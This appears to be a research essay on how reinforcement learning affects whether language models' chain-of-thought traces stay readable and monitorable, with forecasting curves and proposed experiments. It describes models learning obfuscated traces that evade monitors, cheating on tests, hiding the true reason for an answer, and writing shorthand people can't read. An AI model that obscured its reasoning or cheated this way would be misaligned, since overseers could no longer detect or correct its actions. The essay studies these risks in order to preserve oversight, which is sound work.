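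According to OpenAI, outcome-only RL, which never penalises the trace, teaches the model that it can think there without punishment and selects the reasoning most useful for reaching a good answer. Rewarding style weakens both effects, because a trace can then earn reward without being useful. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a review of published training recipes, calls it a "happy accident" that models still mostly reason in ways people can understand, and urges close attention to post-training practices that might change this.

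R1's training combined several kinds of pressure. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but its harmlessness reward model scored the trace as well. An R1 trace without harmful content is therefore weak evidence about what the model would have written without the harmlessness reward. DeepSeek exposed traces to a grader on purpose, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have done so by accident. DeepSeek also warns that R1's vivid first-person style reflects the company's design choices and may win more trust than it deserves.

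Defenders of these measures can reply that the harm depends on what the reward is based on. A language reward is computed by counting words and gives no credit for hiding a plan, since a model can write "I'll hard-code the expected value" as easily in one language as in a mixture. Under the framework that sorts trace rewards into conflicting, orthogonal and aligned, a language reward would usually be orthogonal. The exception is a task where switching languages helps the model reason, so that it has to drop part of its written reasoning to satisfy the reward.

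*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which training against a monitor can distort the trace even when the monitor sees only the output. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. Safe-looking traces may also make safe-looking outputs more likely, so RL reinforces them. The paper proposes a mitigation for each problem, and together they improved the trade-off between monitorability and task performance.

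Anwar and colleagues' reward answers part of the objection. A decorative trace gets zero reward because swapping it for another trace leaves the output equally likely, and training includes no monitor that the model could learn to evade. However, the reward only measures whether the trace predicts the output. Suppose a model picks an answer because of a planted hint and writes only "The answer is C". If its other traces for that question lead to other letters, this trace receives close to the maximum reward without giving any reason for the choice. Such a trace may be enough to spot a harmful action in advance, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know why the model acted.

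The disagreement is therefore partly about what readers want from a trace, and an experiment could test the rest. Researchers could start with a model with a known bad habit, such as cheating on tests, and continue outcome RL on two copies, one with a readability reward and one without. At each checkpoint, they would measure how often the model cheats and how often a monitor not used in training catches it. If the traces become easier to read and the monitor catches at least as large a share of the cheats, the reward is making the traces better evidence of what the model does. If the model cheats as often as before and the monitor catches fewer cases, the reward is only making the traces look like better evidence.

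## Estimating readability at ten to a thousand times more training

No developer has published readability scores from a frontier-scale RL run. Any claim about readability at that scale is therefore an extrapolation from smaller runs, and it depends mostly on the shape of the curve the forecaster assumes.

### Two scores, five forecasts

Suppose a judge model rates a model's traces at 95 out of 100 after 1 unit of RL compute and at 90 after 10 units. Each curve in this table passes through both scores.

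| Assumed curve | Score at 100 units | Score at 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: every unit costs the same | 40 | −460 |
| Square root: the loss grows with the square root of compute | 74 | 24 |
| Odds: every tenfold increase multiplies the odds by 0.47 | 81 | 67 |
| Logarithm: every tenfold increase costs 5 points | 85 | 80 |
| Plateau | About 90 | About 90 |

The straight line reaches zero at 172 units, so it can't hold for long. The square-root curve describes random drift, in which many small random steps typically lead to a distance from the start proportional to the square root of the number of steps. OpenAI lists noise in RL updates among the possible causes of drift, and readability would follow this curve if it fell in proportion to that distance. The odds curve treats the score like a probability, so a score of 95 is odds of 19 to 1 and a score of 90 is odds of 9 to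 1. On this curve, the score falls slowly near the top of the scale and faster in the middle, but never below zero.

None of these curves would capture a threshold effect. The private shorthand in the earlier example spread slowly at first and then quickly. The scores of 95 and 90 could both come from the slow early part, and the score at 300 units could be 30.

Measurement error widens the range further. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the logarithmic forecast for 1,000 units is 80 with a 95% interval from 66 to 94, even if the logarithm is the right curve. More checkpoints between 1 and 10 units would reduce the effect of noise but barely help in choosing a curve, because the straight line and the logarithm never differ by more than 1.3 points in that range. One checkpoint at 30 units would be more useful, because the straight line predicts 79 there, the square root 85,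 the logarithm 88 and the plateau 90.

The controllability figures in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* show the same problem with real data. GPT-5.5 scored 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Extrapolating from the first two scores by adding the same number of percentage points would have predicted 30.5% for Astra. Multiplying the score by the same ratio would have given an impossible 152%, and multiplying the odds by the same ratio would have given 68%. The odds method came closest, but we know that only in hindsight, and the three releases aren't equal steps of RL compute. Still, it is a sensible default for a score that can't go below 0% or above 100%.

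### How reward grows with RL compute

Researchers have studied the growth of reward much more closely than the loss of readability. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, in a project led from Meta. They fit the share of held-out problems that a model solves, $R$, with an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute $C$:

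$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. Suppose a model has a starting pass rate of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60, a $C_{mid}$ of 5,000 GPU-hours and a $B$ of 1. It reaches 0.40 after 5,000 GPU-hours and 0.56 after 45,000. Ten times more compute would then add less than 0.04.

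The fit predicted later training well. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8B model, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they extended a fit from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These fits extrapolate by 2 and 2.8 times from many closely spaced measurements that follow a curve of known shape, while the forecast for 1,000 units in the first table extrapolates by 100 times from two points.

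The curve also depends on the training recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that do better at small compute can fall behind at large compute. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the reward curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If such a detail can change the reward curve that much, a readability curve measured with one recipe may poorly predict readability under another.

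*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both an S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute as local approximations to the same training dynamics. The fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training mixtures and test domains than for others. The two shapes can agree over the measured range and diverge beyond it, as the plateau and the logarithm do in the readability example.

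Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3 to estimate that 10,000 times more RL compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more inference compute. He also argues that much of the gain from RL comes from the model learning to use much longer traces well, about 30 times longer in one comparison. If he is right, trace length will keep changing as RL grows, so a forecast of whole-trace readability has to include a forecast of length.

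*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, replies that the evidence for Ord's slope is thin, because the charts have few points and no absolute compute figures, and that better algorithms can steepen the slope. Its figures suggest that traces may get shorter at a fixed level of ability. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Trace length could therefore raise or lower a readability score, depending on whether the forecaster follows the hardest tasks a model can do or a fixed set of questions.

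### How much more RL developers can buy

The meaning of a forecast for a thousand times more RL depends on the starting point. Developers have already used well over a thousand times the compute of Sullivan and Koller's small runs, so a forecast at that scale is about existing models, and their developers could check it today. No one can yet check a forecast for a thousand times the RL compute of a current frontier model, because no model has been trained with that much.

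Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had scaled RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because RL had started with so little compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further raises the total cost substantially. xAI's published chart suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expects RL compute to grow only as fast as total training compute after that, about fourfold a year. The table starts from a model that used equal compute for RL and pretraining, and applies that growth rate to its RL compute.

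| Increase in RL compute | Increase in total training compute | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 1.7 |
| 100 times | 50.5 times | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 500.5 times | 5.0 |

Ord thinks another 10- or 100-fold increase in RL training is "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Epoch AI also sees limited room for further scaling and adds that developers may run out of suitable problems. By the time anyone could afford a thousandfold increase, developers will probably have changed their architectures and training data, so a curve fitted to today's models would be little help in predicting readability at that scale.

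Outsiders don't know the starting point well either. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, based on 2 trillion generated tokens. That token count looks far too high. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million outputs, so it would have needed nearly 400,000 tokens per output to reach that total, and R1 used fewer GPU-hours than R1-Zero. At 10,000 tokens per output, R1-Zero's total would be about 53 billion. If an estimate for one of the best documented models can be off by a factor of 40, an outsider's estimate for a secretive developer's model could put it in the wrong column of a forecast.

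### Compute, reward gained or new tasks

Readability may not track training compute, even if we know the compute exactly. It could instead track how much reward the model has gained, or how many new kinds of task it has had to learn.

Suppose readability falls in proportion to the reward gained, and the reward follows Khatri and colleagues' curve with $B = 1$ and $C_{mid} = 5$ units of training. The model has then made 17% of its total gain at 1 unit, 67% at 10 units and 95% at 100. If its readability score falls from 95 to 90 between 1 and 10 units, the score will be about 87 at both 100 and 1,000 units, because little reward is left to gain after 100.

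Comparing models of different sizes could show whether readability depends on RL compute or on reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' study matched the 8B model with one-sixth of the RL compute. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers readability by 5 points, the larger model's traces should be about 4 points more readable at equal reward. If readability depends on reward instead, the two models' traces should be equally readable. Model size could also affect wording, so a convincing comparison would need several sizes.

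Khatri and colleagues' curve applies to a fixed model trained repeatedly on the same problems, whereas frontier developers keep adding tasks. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL beyond maths and coding. If drift comes mainly from learning new tasks, as Sullivan and Koller propose, spending ten times more compute on familiar problems might not reduce readability, while spending the same amount on five new domains might reduce it a lot. Compute would then predict readability only because developers tend to add tasks as they add compute.

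Task novelty seems the best of the three on present evidence, but it is the hardest to use. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training tasks, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how new a task is to a model. A forecaster will probably have to use compute as the axis and say which tasks the measured run included.

### Why the decline might continue

The basic argument is that outcome rewards don't favor clear wording. Korbak and colleagues note that in earlier training, models learned almost entirely from text that people had written or judged. Outcome-based RL doesn't tie models to human text in this way, and they expect the risk of less readable reasoning to grow if developers scale it up significantly. As RL compute approaches that of pretraining, human text shapes a smaller share of what the model learns.

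Sullivan and Koller make the strongest claim, that drift comes with the new tasks needed to advance the frontier, but their theorem about limiting drift doesn't carry over to readability. They say they haven't established how steeply drift must rise with reward, and that this probably depends on the task. Their argument therefore supports a decline in readability but doesn't favour any row of the first table.

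Readability is more likely to keep declining if unreadable text helps the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Arun Jose in which removing illegible passages from traces considerably reduced performance. They also cite 2026 work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text into a form that models can read but people can't, with little loss of information. Limiting trace length encourages models to write this way. The SPAR group, by contrast, concluded that its small models had learned to ignore their nonsense tokens. Both findings could be right, since a high sampling temperature may leave behind useless tokens while a length limit may lead to useful shorthand.

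### Why it might slow or stop

Models trained with RL tend to stay close to what the base model already does. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on maths for 200 steps and compared the solution strategies it used before and after, on 240 questions with 16 outputs each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the trained model's outputs used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts. Even that figure overstates the novelty, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

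Their mathematical model suggests how this could carry over to writing style, although they studied strategies, not wording. As in the earlier language-switching example, a tiny KL penalty preserves the base model's mix of equally successful styles. With no penalty, the trained model settles on the style that was more common at the start. This favours readability, because pretrained models mostly write ordinary language.

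The same model gives a less reassuring prediction for problems outside the training set. For a new problem, long training with a tiny penalty keeps only the strategies that worked on the most training problems, with each problem weighted by its similarity to the new one. If shorthand works on 1,000 equally similar problems and plain writing on 990, only the shorthand survives. Small differences in usefulness would therefore matter a great deal after long training, even if a short experiment couldn't detect them. The model leaves out the sampling noise in real training.

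The most relevant evidence against a steep decline comes from OpenAI, where monitorability changed little over two frontier runs. Another reason for optimism is that Anwar and colleagues partly restored monitorability in models they had deliberately damaged. A developer that saw readability falling could add a similar training stage, so a forecast should specify whether it assumes such an intervention. Otherwise, a later recovery could make the forecast look wrong even if it was right about outcome training alone.

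Most of these arguments are reasons for drift to be slow, not for it to stop. The exception is that drift would plateau once a model has no more reward to gain on a fixed set of tasks. If a developer keeps adding unfamiliar tasks, a slow decline in readability seems more likely than a permanent plateau, although the evidence is too weak to say how slow.

### What developers have said they expect

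OpenAI's statements about monitoring its models' reasoning have become less optimistic over about a year. In December 2025, it warned only that much larger RL runs might degrade monitorability. In March 2026, it called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" but warned that this could break down. By November, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues expected monitoring to get harder. According to Financial Express, OpenAI is also looking into monitoring a model's internal activations, which would reduce its reliance on readable text.

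The December statement covers only RL, while the November one also covers other causes, so a forecaster can't use the change in tone to measure RL's effect.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from outside the companies. It reports that the institute's pre-release model tests indicate that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. None of these statements gives an expected readability score or a rate of decline per unit of RL.

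### How to report a forecast

A forecast of readability needs at least a range, the curve or curves behind it, and the largest run that anyone actually measured. For the example at the start of this section, a good report might read:

We forecast a judge's readability score for one 7B model on held-out maths problems, assuming the reward and training tasks stay the same. The largest run measured used 10 units of RL compute and scored 90. At 100 units, we forecast a score of 74 to 90, based on square-root, odds, logarithmic and plateau curves. At 1,000 units, the same curves give 24 to 90, so we make no single forecast. A threshold effect could put the score below either range.

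The report should state how compute was measured, how far the estimate extrapolates, and whether trace length is expected to change. Khatri and colleagues' results support extrapolating only reward, and only to two or three times the measured compute. At ten times, a range of predictions from several curves represents the uncertainty better than a confidence interval from one curve, which assumes that curve is right.

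Giving the probability that the score will fall below a level that matters is more useful than averaging the curves, which can mislead. If a forecaster gives equal weight to the plateau and the square root, the average at 1,000 units is 57, a score that neither curve predicts. If a monitor stops working reliably below 70, the same forecaster would put the chance of a score below 70 at zero at 100 units and 50% at 1,000.

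### Observations that would change the forecast most

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Within one run, the loss per tenfold increase in compute stays the same, grows or shrinks | A logarithm if it stays the same, a square root or threshold if it grows, a plateau if it shrinks |
| Deleting garbled passages lowers accuracy more at later checkpoints | Unreadable text has become useful, so the decline will probably continue |
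| Readability is flat while a model repeats familiar problems and drops when new kinds of task arrive | Novelty matters more than compute |
| Models of different sizes have equally readable traces at equal reward | Readability follows reward, so it should level off with it |
| Readability falls again soon after ordinary RL resumes following a recovery stage | Remedies delay the decline unless the developer keeps applying them |
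| A developer publishes the share of garbled traces against relative RL compute for a frontier run | The frontier trend directly, with much less extrapolation |

The last observation would matter most, and it wouldn't require absolute compute figures. A plot with the horizontal axis marked 1, 10 and 100 would be enough.

Meta may be able to provide the first without any new training. During the 8B run, Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, generating 16 outputs for each. Over 7,400 steps that comes to about 1.2 million traces, covering a 74-fold range of training on a recipe whose starting point had no KL term. If Meta kept the traces, a judge model could score a sample from each checkpoint for a small fraction of the run's cost.
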